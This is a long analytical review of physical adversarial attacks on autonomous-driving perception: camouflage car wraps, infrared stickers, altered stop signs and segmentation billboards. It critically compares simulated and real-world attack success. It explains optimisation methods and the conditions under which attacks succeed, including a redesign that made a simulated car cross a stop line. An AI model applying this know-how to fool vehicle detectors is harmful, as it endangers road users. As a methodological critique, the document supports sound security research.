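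To fit the pattern to the Peugeot, Di and colleagues matched the bonnet, doors, roof and boot of the two cars and moved each piece of texture across with

$$u_t = D\,S\,u_s + t,$$

where u_s is a spot in the old texture and u_t the corresponding spot in the new one. D turns or mirrors the piece, S stretches it by separate horizontal and vertical factors, and t shifts it. They then rotated and resized the pieces to fit the panels and blended the seams with Poisson fusion, a technique that keeps the contrasts inside a piece but makes its edges match the neighbouring piece.

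They also had to enlarge the pattern, which was made for a 1:24 model car, so each square millimetre had to cover 576 on the real car. They first enlarged the image by ordinary interpolation, which blurs it, and then sharpened it with SwinIR, a neural network that fills in plausible fine detail. SwinIR isn't trained to fool detectors, so the detail it adds may look crisp but contribute nothing to the attack. Di and colleagues list the enlargement among the likely causes of the loss. They don't report a simulated test of the finished design on a 3D Peugeot, which would have shown how much the refitting and enlargement weakened the attack.

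Before printing the pattern, the researchers adjusted any colours the printer could not reproduce. They chose a matte PVC film to reduce glare. They left the windows, wheels and headlights uncovered.

They parked the car facing north, south, east and west in turn, photographed it while walking around it at two distances, and took more pictures from a rooftop about two storeys up. The 394 photographs include both the plain and the wrapped car, but they did not report how many show each. Making and fitting the film took about a week, so the light and the camera positions differ between the two sets. Because of this, they could not compare matching photographs and compared overall rates instead.

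### What survived on the real car

Di and colleagues report simulated, model-car and full-size results for three detectors: YOLOv5 from 2020, and YOLOv8 and RT-DETR from 2023. RT-DETR is a transformer, while the YOLO models are mainly convolutional. The group used all three with standard weights trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and didn't retrain them. The table gives the miss rates, and the attack effects and retained effects calculated from them.

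| Detector | Setting | Miss rate, plain car | Miss rate, camouflaged car | Attack effect | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Simulation | 28.78% | 59.50% | 30.72 points | |
| YOLOv5 | 1:24 model | 31.56% | 19.84% | −11.72 points | −38% |
| YOLOv5 | Peugeot 307 | 3.87% | 17.00% | 13.13 points | 43% |
| YOLOv8 | Simulation | 29.20% | 63.20% | 34.00 points | |
| YOLOv8 | 1:24 model | 39.66% | 47.29% | 7.63 points | 22% |
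| YOLOv8 | Peugeot 307 | 4.66% | 10.50% | 5.84 points | 17% |
| RT-DETR | Simulation | 13.09% | 63.27% | 50.18 points | |
| RT-DETR | 1:24 model | 32.78% | 62.78% | 30.00 points | 60% |
| RT-DETR | Peugeot 307 | 0.00% | 2.50% | 2.50 points | 5% |

The group reports that the attack's effect fell by "approximately 60%" from simulation to the real car. That figure is close only for YOLOv5, which lost 57% of the effect, while YOLOv8 lost 83% and RT-DETR lost 95%. The average effect across the three detectors fell from 38.3 points to 7.2, a loss of about 81%.

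The clean baselines also differ greatly. YOLOv5 missed 29% of the plain cars in simulation but only 4% of the plain Peugeots. The normalised effect counts only cars the detector would otherwise have found, which lowers the surviving share to 32% for YOLOv5, 13% for YOLOv8 and 4% for RT-DETR.

### The model car in between

Di and colleagues say the camouflage's effect weakens progressively from simulation to model car to real car. The miss rates fit this description for RT-DETR and, less clearly, for YOLOv8. They don't fit it for YOLOv5, which missed the model car less often when it was camouflaged but missed the real Peugeot more often.

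YOLOv5's precision on the model nevertheless fell from 97.40% to 45.13%. Combined with the miss rates, these figures imply that for every 100 plain models photographed, YOLOv5 found about 68 and reported about 2 false boxes. For every 100 camouflaged models, it found about 80 and reported about 97 false boxes. The pattern therefore caused many false detections but did not hide the car. It had the opposite effect on RT-DETR, which missed nearly two thirds of the camouflaged models. RT-DETR's precision fell only from 99.84% to 98.58%, so almost all the boxes it reported were correct.

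False boxes like YOLOv5's may make an approaching vehicle brake needlessly, or do no harm if a correct box covers the same car.

A stricter version of average precision, averaged over required overlaps from 50% to 95%, does show the decline for all three detectors. The score fell by 35 to 46 points in simulation and by 17 to 25 points on the model. On the Peugeot, it fell by 2 points for YOLOv5 and rose slightly for YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. Judged by this score alone, the full-sized camouflage appears to have had almost no effect.

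### Six detectors and a week's difference

Di and colleagues tested three more detectors on the Peugeot but published no simulated results for them. With the camouflage on, the miss rate of YOLO11, from 2024, rose from 4.39% to 7.35%. The miss rates of two older detectors fell, from 14.10% to 12.70% for SSD and from 13.60% to 10.40% for Faster R-CNN. Average precision at 0.5 fell for all six detectors, by between 1.0 and 5.4 points.

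One of the group's explanations for the two drops in miss rate is the week that passed between photographing the plain car and the wrapped one. If different light and camera positions can lower a miss rate by three points, they can also raise it by that much, so the increases for YOLO11 (3.0 points) and RT-DETR (2.5 points) are too small to attribute confidently to the camouflage. If about half of the 394 photographs show the wrapped car, RT-DETR's increase amounts to about five pictures.

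YOLOv5's 13.1-point increase is harder to dismiss. If the photographs were evenly split and independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 5.9 points either way, putting the retained effect between 24% and 62%. The margin would be wider in practice because photographs taken on one walk around a car resemble each other.

Among the YOLO models, the effect shrinks with each newer version, from 13.1 points to 5.8 and then 3.0. Di and colleagues take this as a sign that newer versions are more robust, and point out that the pattern was made for the still older YOLOv3. That may be right, but in simulation the pattern affected YOLOv8 slightly more than YOLOv5. They also suggest that the attack failed against RT-DETR on the Peugeot because transformers rely more on overall shape than on local texture. But RT-DETR was the most affected of the three in simulation, so its design can't explain the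 failure on the real car.

In the successful attacks, the detector either reported nothing or gave the car a label such as "vase", "skateboard" or "suitcase". In the failed ones, the detector's confidence often fell, in one example from 0.90 to 0.74. Di and colleagues counted any box with a confidence of at least 0.25 as a detection, so the camouflage could lower the confidence considerably without changing the miss rate. They believe that the car's outline and its bare windows and wheels gave the detectors enough information to recognize it.

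### Evening and overhead pictures

Di and colleagues took another 200 photographs of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed 7.6% of the cars, compared with 17.0% by day. Faster R-CNN missed 0.5% and SSD missed none. The group concludes that low light weakens the attack because the camera no longer captures the fine texture and the detectors rely on the car's general shape instead.

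The study has no evening pictures of the plain car, and the SSD and Faster R-CNN results suggest that something besides the light changed. Both detectors missed around 14% of plain cars by day and a far smaller share of wrapped cars in the evening. Fading light alone is unlikely to make a wrapped car easier to detect than a plain one in daylight. The evening photographs may show the car from closer up or from better angles. The claim that precision improved is also doubtful for Faster R-CNN, because its evening precision was 87.7% and the only daytime score for the wrapped car is an average precision of 92.0, which is a different measure.

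The group took 26 overhead pictures from a drone. YOLOv5 labelled the wrapped car a snowboard, YOLOv9 and DETR labelled it a cell phone, and Faster R-CNN labelled it a bottle. Pictures from above show mostly the roof, which the pattern covers completely, and few of the wheels and windows that help a detector from the side. The camouflage could therefore plausibly work better from above. But Di and colleagues give no success rates for these pictures. They also have no overhead pictures of the plain car for comparison, and detectors trained mainly on street-level photographs may well mislabel even an ordinary car seen from above.

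### Why the drop has several possible causes

The Peugeot test is a same-method pair, because both the pattern and the car changed between the simulation and the physical test. The group stretched, cut, blended and enlarged the simulated pattern to fit a car of another shape. The test photographs were much easier for the detectors than the simulated images, as the clean baselines show. The pattern had not been optimised against any of the detectors compared, so the attack had no spare effectiveness to absorb a loss in the physical test.

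A new car shape alone doesn't necessarily make a camouflage pattern fail. Liu and colleagues found that a pattern optimised for an SUV still worked well when applied directly to a sports car and a minibus. But they didn't have to enlarge it for a real car, and they designed the pattern from the start to fool many detectors. The comparison makes the enlargement, the printing and the easier photographs somewhat more likely causes than the change of car, but it can't separate their effects.

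The size of the simulated effect is also uncertain. In the 2025 paper, Cai and colleagues report that the pattern lowered YOLOv5's simulated precision from 75.4% to 36.2%, a fall of 39 percentage points. In the 2026 preprint, the corresponding fall is 26 points, from 78.39% to 52.12%. Precision on the Peugeot fell by 5.4 points, which is 14% of the larger simulated fall and 21% of the smaller one.

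The earlier paper also includes a control that the real-car test lacks, a texture of random noise. In simulation, the noise lowered the precision of five detectors from 72.5% to 61.2% on average, and the optimised pattern lowered it to 42.9%, so random noise produced 38% of the full effect. If the same held on the road, YOLOv5 might have missed some of the wrapped Peugeots merely because they looked odd. Repeating the road test with a randomly patterned wrap would show whether this happened.

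### Aluminium stickers on a Mercedes

An earlier test on real cars had much better controls and very different results. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024), Zhu, Liu and colleagues attacked a detector that works on thermal infrared images, which record heat radiation from surfaces. A surface's brightness in these images depends on its temperature and its emissivity, the share of heat radiation it gives off compared with a perfect emitter. Aluminium has an emissivity of about 0.1 and a car's painted steel about 0.8, so aluminium film looks dark even when it is as warm as the car.

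The attack uses five such stickers and varies only their shapes and positions. The software creates each sticker's outline by deforming a 3D blob and tracing its shadow. It adjusts the blob and the sticker's position to lower the detector's confidence that an object is present, with penalties that keep the outline smooth enough to cut out. It also uses expectation over transformation to allow for errors in cutting and sticking and for changes in surface temperature. Each sticker is 0.08 millimetres thick, takes about 13 minutes to make and costs about 20 US cents.

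The simulated car was unusually close to the real one. One member of the team owned a Mercedes-Benz A200L, so the team photographed a car of this type with an infrared camera while the engine was running, and pasted the pictures onto a 3D model. They fine-tuned the victim model, Faster R-CNN, on infrared street scenes and used it for the optimisation, the simulated test and the physical test.

The physical tests used two A200L cars, one black and one white, on a sunny day of about 25 °C. The researchers tested the same car in succession with optimised stickers, randomly shaped stickers and no stickers. They sampled 3,688 images from 30 videos taken in open-air and underground car parks. They also tested a 1:24 model car, heated with hot water to imitate a running engine.

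| Setting | No stickers | Random stickers | Optimised stickers | Attack effect | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2.10% | 18.26% | 96.31% | 94.21 points | |
| 1:24 model | 19.08% | 35.37% | 84.86% | 65.78 points | 70% |
| Real cars, engine running | 0.66% | 6.21% | 91.49% | 90.83 points | 96% |
| Real cars, engine off for an hour | 1.86% | 5.72% | 88.42% | 86.56 points | 92% |

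The percentages are miss rates. The results with random stickers rule out the possibility that any strange-looking car would fool the detector. On the real cars with the engine running, the miss rate was 85 percentage points higher with the optimised stickers than with the random ones, compared with 78 points higher in simulation. The part of the effect that depends on the design therefore carried over fully to the real cars.

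The attack worked less well on the model car than on the real ones, contrary to what the Peugeot study would suggest, so a scale model can understate an attack as well as overstate it. Part of the gap comes from the detector already missing 19% of the models without stickers. After normalising for this, the effect on the model is 84% of the simulated one, instead of 70%. The rest may come from the heating, because Zhu and colleagues had copied the heat pattern of a real car with an engine, and a toy warmed with water presumably looks different in infrared.

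### Why the stickers held up better

The stickers avoided most of the steps that could have damaged the Peugeot's camouflage. Zhu and colleagues designed them for the type of car they tested, and the stickers had no colours to print or fine detail to enlarge. The group also attacked the same detector in simulation and in the real world. Detectors that played no part in the optimisation would allow a fairer comparison with the Peugeot, but the group tested six of those only in simulation, where the stickers hid the car in 73% to 96% of cases. One of them, YOLOv3, missed 87% of cars with the stickers, but it also missed 50% of cars with random stickers and 25% of cars without any.

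The confidence thresholds also favour the stickers. Zhu and colleagues counted a car as missed when the detector's confidence was below 0.6, while Di and colleagues set the limit at 0.25. A confidence of 0.5 would therefore count as a success for the stickers on the Mercedes but a failure for the camouflage wrap on the Peugeot. With a threshold of 0.6, the Peugeot's miss rates would be at least as high as the published ones, with and without the wrap, but the published averages aren't enough to calculate the difference.

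The 96% also has weaknesses. In simulation, the success rate was averaged over camera angles ranging from level with the car to directly overhead. In the car parks, the camera stood one to two metres above the ground, where the roof sticker was barely visible. The two tests therefore cover different sets of views, and the real-car test provides no evidence about how well the attack works from above. The 3,688 images come to about 123 per video, and many are probably near-duplicates, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests. Still, sampling error could hardly explain a gap between 91% and 6%.

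The studies differ in almost every respect that matters, so they don't show that infrared attacks transfer to reality and visible-light attacks don't. One difference is that the infrared detector, after general pre-training, was trained on only 7,160 infrared images. Di and colleagues suspect that the size and variety of COCO helped the detectors resist their camouflage. If so, a detector with less varied training would have been easier to fool.

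### Counting only the cars that disappear

A more recent test on a full-sized car builds the clean baseline into its definition of success. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) attacks BEVFormer, a network that combines several camera views into an overhead map of the surroundings and locates vehicles in three dimensions. The researchers optimised the pattern on a simulated Audi E-Tron and stuck a printed version on a full-size Audi. They collected pictures of a car in ordinary paint, in the older CNCA camouflage and in the new camouflage, so they can compare the two adversarial patterns on a real vehicle.

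They define the physical attack success rate as

$$\frac{\text{cars detected in ordinary paint but missed in camouflage}}{\text{cars detected in ordinary paint}}.$$

This excludes cars that the detector would have missed anyway, but it also leaves out any that the camouflage makes easier to detect. If Faster R-CNN's miss rates on the Peugeot came from 1,000 matching pairs of photographs, the detector would have missed the plain car in 136 and the wrapped car in 104. If the wrap had hidden the car in 50 pairs and revealed it in 82, the success rate would be 50 out of the 864 pairs in which the detector found the plain car, or 5.8%, even though it found the wrapped car more often. An unpainted car photographed on two different days would also have a success rate above zero, because the detector would find it in some of the first day's pictures and miss it in the matching ones from the second.

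## Does a simulator predict when an altered road sign will work?

In simulation, two well-known attacks on stop signs had success rates within seven percentage points of those their inventors had measured with real signs. It is less certain whether a simulator can also predict where on a car's approach the detector will miss the sign, or which of several altered signs will work best. Most studies of signs tested one of these two predictions, usually with very few signs and no unaltered sign for comparison.

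### Three ways to agree

Simulated and physical results agree in level if the attack succeeds about equally often in both. They agree in rank if both put the signs in the same order from most to least successful. They correlate if they rise and fall together, for example as the car gets closer to the sign. The retained effect measures only level. Suppose three signs succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated frames but in 30%, 20% and 10% of real ones. The rank agreement and correlation are perfect, but the simulator overstates every success rate by 60 percentage points.

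The timing of missed detections matters because the tracker in the driving software that Shen and colleagues tested drops a stop sign only after the detector has missed it in 40 frames in a row, or two seconds. In that time, a car travels about 9 metres at 10 mph and about 27 metres at 30 mph. An attack that hides the sign in 60% of frames may therefore have no effect if the misses are scattered, but may make the car run the sign if they come in one block before the braking point.

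### Twenty real drives and one simulated drive

Shen and colleagues tested how closely their simulator matches reality using ShapeShifter, a 2018 attack that puts an adversarial pattern on a stop sign to fool the Faster R-CNN detector. They printed the altered sign, fixed it over a portable stop sign and reserved a dead-end, single-lane road. They drove a car towards the sign at 10 mph from 300 feet (91 metres) away, filming through the windscreen with an iPhone 11. They made 20 drives with the sign in different placements and compared them with a drive on a similar road in the SVL simulator, which they ran only once because simulated results hardly vary from run to run.

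The detector gave each frame a confidence that it contained a stop sign. After matching the timing of the recordings, the group calculated Pearson's correlation between the simulated drive and each real one:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}},$$

where s_i and p_i are the simulated and physical confidences at moment i, and s̄ and p̄ are their averages. The correlation averaged 0.75, ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 and was statistically significant for every drive. Shen and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as strong, and they concluded that the simulator is good enough for evaluating this type of attack.

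### What the correlation leaves out

The formula for r subtracts each variable's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so halving every confidence score from the physical tests leaves r unchanged. The invented figures below show how much the simulated and physical results can differ without affecting r. A sign counts as detected if its confidence is at least 0.3, the threshold Shen and colleagues used for Faster R-CNN.

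| Distance to the sign | Simulator, altered sign | Road, altered sign | Road, unaltered sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 60 m | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 40 m | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 20 m | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 10 m | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Miss rate | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Correlation with the simulator | | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The altered sign on the road correlates perfectly with the simulated one, although the detector misses the sign on the road twice as often. More worryingly, the last column shows that an unaltered sign, which the detector never misses, also correlates with the simulated attack at 0.91, because all signs look bigger as a car approaches.

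Real measurements show the same problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed altered and unaltered stop signs outdoors and reported how often detectors found them in nine distance bands between 4 and 45 metres. For four combinations of an attack and a YOLO detector, the rates for the altered and the unaltered sign correlate at between 0.92 and 0.97. So a simulator that left out the attack altogether could still correlate well with a real attack. (Rates averaged over a whole band are smoother than frame-by-frame confidences, so these correlations aren't directly comparable with 0.75.)

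The objection may apply less to ShapeShifter. In the simulator at 10 mph, it hid the sign in 91% of frames within 10 metres but in only 67% of those within 30 metres, even though a sign should be easier to detect as it gets bigger. If the real sign also became harder to detect close up, part of the correlation would come from the attack itself. Driving past an unaltered sign in both settings would have helped to separate the effect of the attack from that of the sign's apparent size, but Shen and colleagues don't describe such a comparison.

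The statistical significance of the correlation adds little. Each drive lasted about 20 seconds at 20 readings per second, and with around 400 independent readings even a correlation of 0.1 would be significant. Neighbouring frames are far from independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. It would be more useful to know how well the 20 real drives correlate with each other. If two real drives typically reach only 0.8, the simulator predicts a real drive about as well as another real drive does.

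Shen and colleagues moved the real sign between drives but simulated only one drive, so the experiment can't show whether the simulator would have predicted which placements made the attack work best.

### How close the success rates came

An appendix to the same study provides better evidence. Shen and colleagues used ShapeShifter's published code to generate a sign, put it in the simulator and tested it at the 15 combinations of distance and angle that the attack's inventors had used. The attack succeeded at 12 of them in the simulator and at 11 in the inventors' own tests. The results differed only at 25 feet straight ahead, where the attack worked in the simulator but not in the inventors' test.

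The two tests therefore agree on 14 of the 15 combinations. If the 11 real successes had fallen at random among the 15, the chance that all of them would be among the 12 simulated successes would be below 1%. This is a same-method pair, because Shen and colleagues generated the pattern again, but unlike the correlation, it directly tests at which distances and angles the attack works.

They did the same with Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), another 2018 stop-sign attack, aimed at the YOLOv2 detector. Within 30 feet, the attack succeeded in 66.4% of simulated frames, compared with 63.5% in the original outdoor test. Wang and colleagues later repeated the outdoor test with their own reproduction of the attack and got 61.0%. The simulator was nearly as close to the original result as this second outdoor test was.

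These figures hold only for a camera that moves straight towards the sign, as in the earlier tests, but real stop signs stand beside the road. When Wang and colleagues filmed from the driving lane, RP2 hid the sign in 41.8% of frames at 4 to 5 metres and 10.0% at 5 to 10 metres, or about 15% from 4 to 10 metres. Even a perfect simulation of the head-on test would have badly overestimated how often the attack hides a roadside sign.

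The simulator also seems to make distant signs too easy to detect. In a purely simulated test in SVL, YOLOv2 still detected a sign altered with one version of RP2 in 99% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. Outdoors, the same detector found an unaltered sign only 31% of the time at that distance, and never beyond 20 metres. Differences between the phone and the simulated camera may explain some of this. Although the simulated and real-world results agree closely within 30 feet, the simulator may get the attack's success rate wrong further away, where a car has to start braking.

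### Three signs in a car park

A second experiment with ShapeShifter tested whether a simulator ranks attacks correctly. *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) presents PARAPET, a tool that uses the CARLA simulator to search for ways to get an altered stop sign past a car's defences. The search varies the pattern's strength, the sign's height and its tilt in three directions. The defence checks the outputs of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, against the car's GPS position and a map of known stop signs, and alerts the driver if they are inconsistent.

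PARAPET scores each altered sign by whether the detectors miss it, whether the alert comes in time to brake and how noticeable the change is to people. In the paper, a low score means the sign comes close to causing unsafe behaviour. The researchers picked signs with the lowest, an average and the highest simulated score, printed them to scale and tested them with a camera-equipped vehicle in a city car park at midday.

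| Pattern setting (lower is stronger) | Height change | Roll, pitch, yaw | Simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0077 | +0.36 ft | 5°, 22°, −23° | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.0100 | −0.48 ft | −12°, −3°, −23° | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 0.0050 | −0.05 ft | 22°, −22°, 5° | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The order is the same in both columns, and Molina-Markham and colleagues infer that what works in simulation is likely to work in practice. But three signs can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would match one time in six. The first two simulated scores also differ by only 0.02, while the simulated and real scores for the same sign differ by 0.14 and 0.17. Without repeated drives, we can't tell whether the order of the real scores, 0.82 and 0.87, would reverse on another day. The test clearly confirms only that the third sign scores highest, which a random guess would get right one time in three.

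The levels agree less well. Assuming the maximum score is 1.00, the first sign fell short of it by 0.32 in the simulator and 0.18 on the real vehicle, and the second by 0.30 and 0.13. The real defence coped better than CARLA predicted. The search also ran for 150 rounds without finding a sign that defeated the defence, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a fully successful attack would transfer from the simulator to the real vehicle. Because the three signs differ in both pattern strength and position, the comparison can't show which of the two the simulator handles correctly.

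### Choosing which signs to print

An older study, *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), used the most signs. Its attacks were meant to make a small classifier trained on German traffic signs report a particular wrong sign. Some designs were altered traffic signs, and others were altered company logos or blank discs with coloured shapes, which the classifier was supposed to mistake for traffic signs.

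They tested each design first as a digital image and then under ten random combinations of changes in brightness, perspective and size. They call the second test "simulated physical", but it has no 3D scene and uses the same kinds of change that were used to optimise the designs.

For the road test, they chose two designs of each type that had done well under the random changes and printed them as posters 30 inches wide. They mounted the posters on a pole and drove past three times at 16 km/h with a GoPro behind the windscreen.

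| Type of sign | Designs tested digitally | Digital success | Success under random changes | Success on the road, two signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered traffic signs | 440 | 54.34% | 36.65% | 92.82% |
| Altered logos | 140 | 85.71% | 65.07% | 52.50% |

The road and simulation results for the traffic signs aren't directly comparable, although the signs appear to work far better on the road. The road figure comes from two of the best designs, while the simulated figures are averages over hundreds, good and bad. Calculating how much of the effect remains on the road would require the simulated scores of the printed signs.

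The effect of this selection is even clearer with a second classifier, which the attack was not optimised against. Altered traffic signs fooled it in only 6.08% of simulated images, but the best printed sign fooled it in 96.68% of road frames.

Altered logos also worked better than altered traffic signs in simulation but worse on the road. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that one logo had a difficult target, while the traffic signs only had to be mistaken for a different speed limit. With two signs of each type, the choice of targets can easily determine which type works better.

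Some signs chosen by simulation were evidently very effective, including the coloured discs, which succeeded in 96.51% of road frames. But nobody printed designs that had done badly in simulation, so we don't know whether the selection helped or whether most designs would have worked. The road figures also leave out every frame in which the system failed to locate the sign. If the camera filmed a sign in thirty frames, and the system located it in ten and misread it in nine of those, the sign would score 90%.

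### Real misses fed into a simulated car

Wang and colleagues avoided the need for realistic rendering by measuring the detectors' errors on real signs. They printed full-sized stop signs carrying three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and filmed them from the driving lane in sunny weather. They calculated how often each detector found the sign in each distance band, using at least 400 frames per band. Then they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign in SVL. The simulator supplied the sign's true position, and the software randomly deleted it at the rate the real detector had missed the sign at that distance. The rest of the system, including tracking, planning and braking, ran as usual.

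None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, even though the highest average success rate was 71.2%. The group thinks this is because the attacks fail at the distances that matter, so the tracker registers the sign before the car must brake. The published detection rates suggest another reason, that detectors often miss distant signs even when they are unaltered. The table compares the average miss rate over the nine distance bands with the average for an unaltered sign.

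| Attack | Detector | Miss rate, altered sign | Miss rate, unaltered sign | Attack effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 5 points |
| SIB | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 9 points |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 9 points |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 15 points |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 5 points |

Nearly all of RP2's apparent success occurs at distances where YOLOv2 can't detect any stop sign, altered or not. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

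Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's approach. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the picture with size s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length. If the car moves at speed v and the camera takes η frames per second, the number of frames per unit of apparent size is

$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}.$$

The camera therefore records far more frames of a small, distant sign than of a large, close one, whereas earlier attacks were trained on all sizes equally. The group matched the training sizes to this formula and left out distances too short for braking to help. At 35 mph, the redesigned FTE attack on YOLOv5 made the simulated car cross the line in all ten runs, up from none. The average miss rate rose much less, from 41.0% to 62.3%, so it was a poor predictor of what the car would do.

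This hybrid method can show whether a car with this software will stop when its detector misses a real sign at the rate measured at each distance. It includes the errors from printing, daylight and a real camera. But it is not a paired test, because the simulated half has no attack result of its own to compare with the physical one. It also doesn't test whether SVL draws an altered sign realistically.

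As described, the random deletion also treats each frame separately, whereas real misses probably come in runs because neighbouring frames look alike. At a miss rate of 60%, the chance of missing 40 given frames in a row is about one in a billion if the misses are independent, but it could be substantial if a patch of glare lasts two seconds. The hybrid may therefore underestimate moderately successful attacks. It may also overestimate very successful ones, because the tracker registers a sign after only a few detections in a row, and real detections probably cluster too.

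The result also depends on the simulated car. When the car used the tracker settings of Autoware, an open-source driving system, the original FTE attack made it cross the line in 50% of runs under gentle braking and in none under hard braking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on real driving systems remains unclear.

### Sign tests from 2025 and 2026

Leaving aside signs that carry written commands for the vehicle, recent work has done little to improve on these comparisons. The closest is *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduces an attack called DiffSign and tests it on the road at distances of up to 30 metres and in closed-loop CARLA simulations, with settings taken from Shen and colleagues' platform. The simulated test counts the trials in which the car stops in response to the attack,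 while the road test records what YOLOv3 detects at each distance, so the ratio of the two results would not give a retained effect. The road test does support the explanation that DiffSign beats the older SIB attack in simulation mainly because it works over a greater range of distances.

*The Outline of Deception* (2025) attacks signs with a pattern along their edges. It tests printed signs photographed at several distances and angles, and the results "generally" match the earlier experiments. But the signs were sheets of A4 paper, much smaller than real signs, so each test distance corresponds to a much greater distance on a road.

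Other groups still test only in simulation. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tests shirts printed to make a car mistake pedestrians for stop signs. It uses only the CARLA simulator because a physical test would be expensive and could endanger the people wearing the shirts.

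## Do attacks with billboards and road patches survive outside the simulator?

Printed billboards and road patches have misled models outside the simulator, but the best-known studies measured different things in the two settings, so their results don't show how much of an attack's effect carries over. The clearest numbers come from a 2025 test on ten street scenes. The patterns fooled four models in 15 of 40 attempts when software placed them in photographs, and in 8 when they were printed. The most detailed billboard study found that an attack can lose much of its effect before it is printed, when the pattern moves from photographs into a 3D scene.

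### Attacking a model that labels every pixel

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) tested whether a billboard can disrupt semantic segmentation, in which a model gives every pixel a label such as road, pavement, car or pedestrian. A roadside billboard doesn't cover the things a car has to recognise, so to do harm it must change the labels of pixels some distance away. This is possible because a segmentation network uses a wide area of the image to label each pixel.

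The attack therefore ignores the pixels of the patch itself and tries to increase the model's error everywhere else. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It keeps growing on pixels that are already wrong, and these can drown out the pixels that the model still labels correctly. Nesti and colleagues separated the two groups and adjusted the patch in the direction

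$$g = \gamma\,\frac{g_{\text{right}}}{\|g_{\text{right}}\|} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{g_{\text{wrong}}}{\|g_{\text{wrong}}\|},$$

where g_right is the gradient from the correctly labelled pixels, g_wrong is the gradient from the others, and γ is the share of pixels outside the patch that are still correct. At first γ is close to 1, so the software concentrates on producing new errors. As the errors spread, it puts more weight on reinforcing them.

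The accuracy measure is mean intersection over union. For one class,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels correctly given the label}}{\text{pixels that have the label, in truth or in the prediction}},$$

and the score is the average over all classes. A score of 100% means that every pixel is right.

### From photographs to a simulated billboard

The group first pasted patches into images from Cityscapes, a collection of urban driving photographs. They optimised each patch on 250 images and tested it on 500 others. They then added three billboards to a CARLA town and attached new patches made for each one. These patches measured 3.75 by 7.5 metres, and the group tested each on 100 images taken from different positions nearby.

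They optimised the patches in three ways. The simplest kept the patch at the centre of the image. The second used expectation over transformation, with random shifts, rescaling and noise. The third, which they call the scene-specific attack, took the exact positions of the camera and billboard from CARLA and used them to warp the patch in every training image. As a control, they used a patch of random colours.

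The table gives scores for the three models that the group tested in both settings, all of which run fast enough for driving. The patch in the photographs is the smallest the group tried. It measures 150 by 300 pixels and covers about 2% of the picture. The CARLA scores are averages over the three billboards.

| Model | Setting | Random patch | Optimised for one position | Optimised for varied positions | Scene-specific |
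|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | Photographs | 70% | 54% | 58% | |
| ICNet | CARLA | 59.3% | 59.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| BiSeNet | Photographs | 63% | 39% | 45% | |
| BiSeNet | CARLA | 50.3% | 49.3% | 46.7% | 44.7% |
| DDRNet | Photographs | 73% | 55% | 65% | |
| DDRNet | CARLA | 59.3% | 59.0% | 52.0% | 51.3% |

The patches optimised for one position lowered scores the most in the photographs, to 16 to 24 points below those with the random patch. In CARLA, scores with these patches were within about a point of those with random colours. Someone who tested only patches pasted into photographs would have picked the one method that fails completely in a 3D scene.

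The patches optimised for varied positions kept some of their effect. Their advantage over the random patch fell from 12 points to 3 for ICNet and from 18 to 4 for BiSeNet, but only from 8 to 7 for DDRNet. The group retrained the models on CARLA images and made new patches, so these figures compare the same method with different models and patches. The CARLA averages include some classes that never appear in the simulated scenes and usually score zero with any patch, which makes every drop in those averages look smaller.

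The attack's effect depended heavily on the billboard's location. The scene-specific patch lowered BiSeNet's score by 13 points at the first billboard but by only 2 at each of the others. DDRNet's largest drop, also 13 points, came at the second billboard.

The random patch is an important control because any patch hides part of the scene. ICNet scored 78% on unaltered photographs and 70% with the small random patch. The longer journal version, *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022), left the patch area out of the score for photographs, and ICNet scored 76% with a random patch of that size. Most of the eight-point loss in the earlier test therefore probably came from covering pixels, which a blank billboard would also do.

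The journal version also reports a CARLA test with two billboards at once, each as large as the single one. The scene-specific attack then lowered the score by an average of 7.2 points compared with random patches across the three models and three scenes, up from 5.7 points with one billboard.

### The poster on the street

For the street test, Nesti and colleagues drove around their city with an action camera on the dashboard and collected 1,000 images. They used these images to optimise a new patch against ICNet with expectation over transformation. They then printed the patch as a 1 by 2 metre poster, along with a random patch of the same size.

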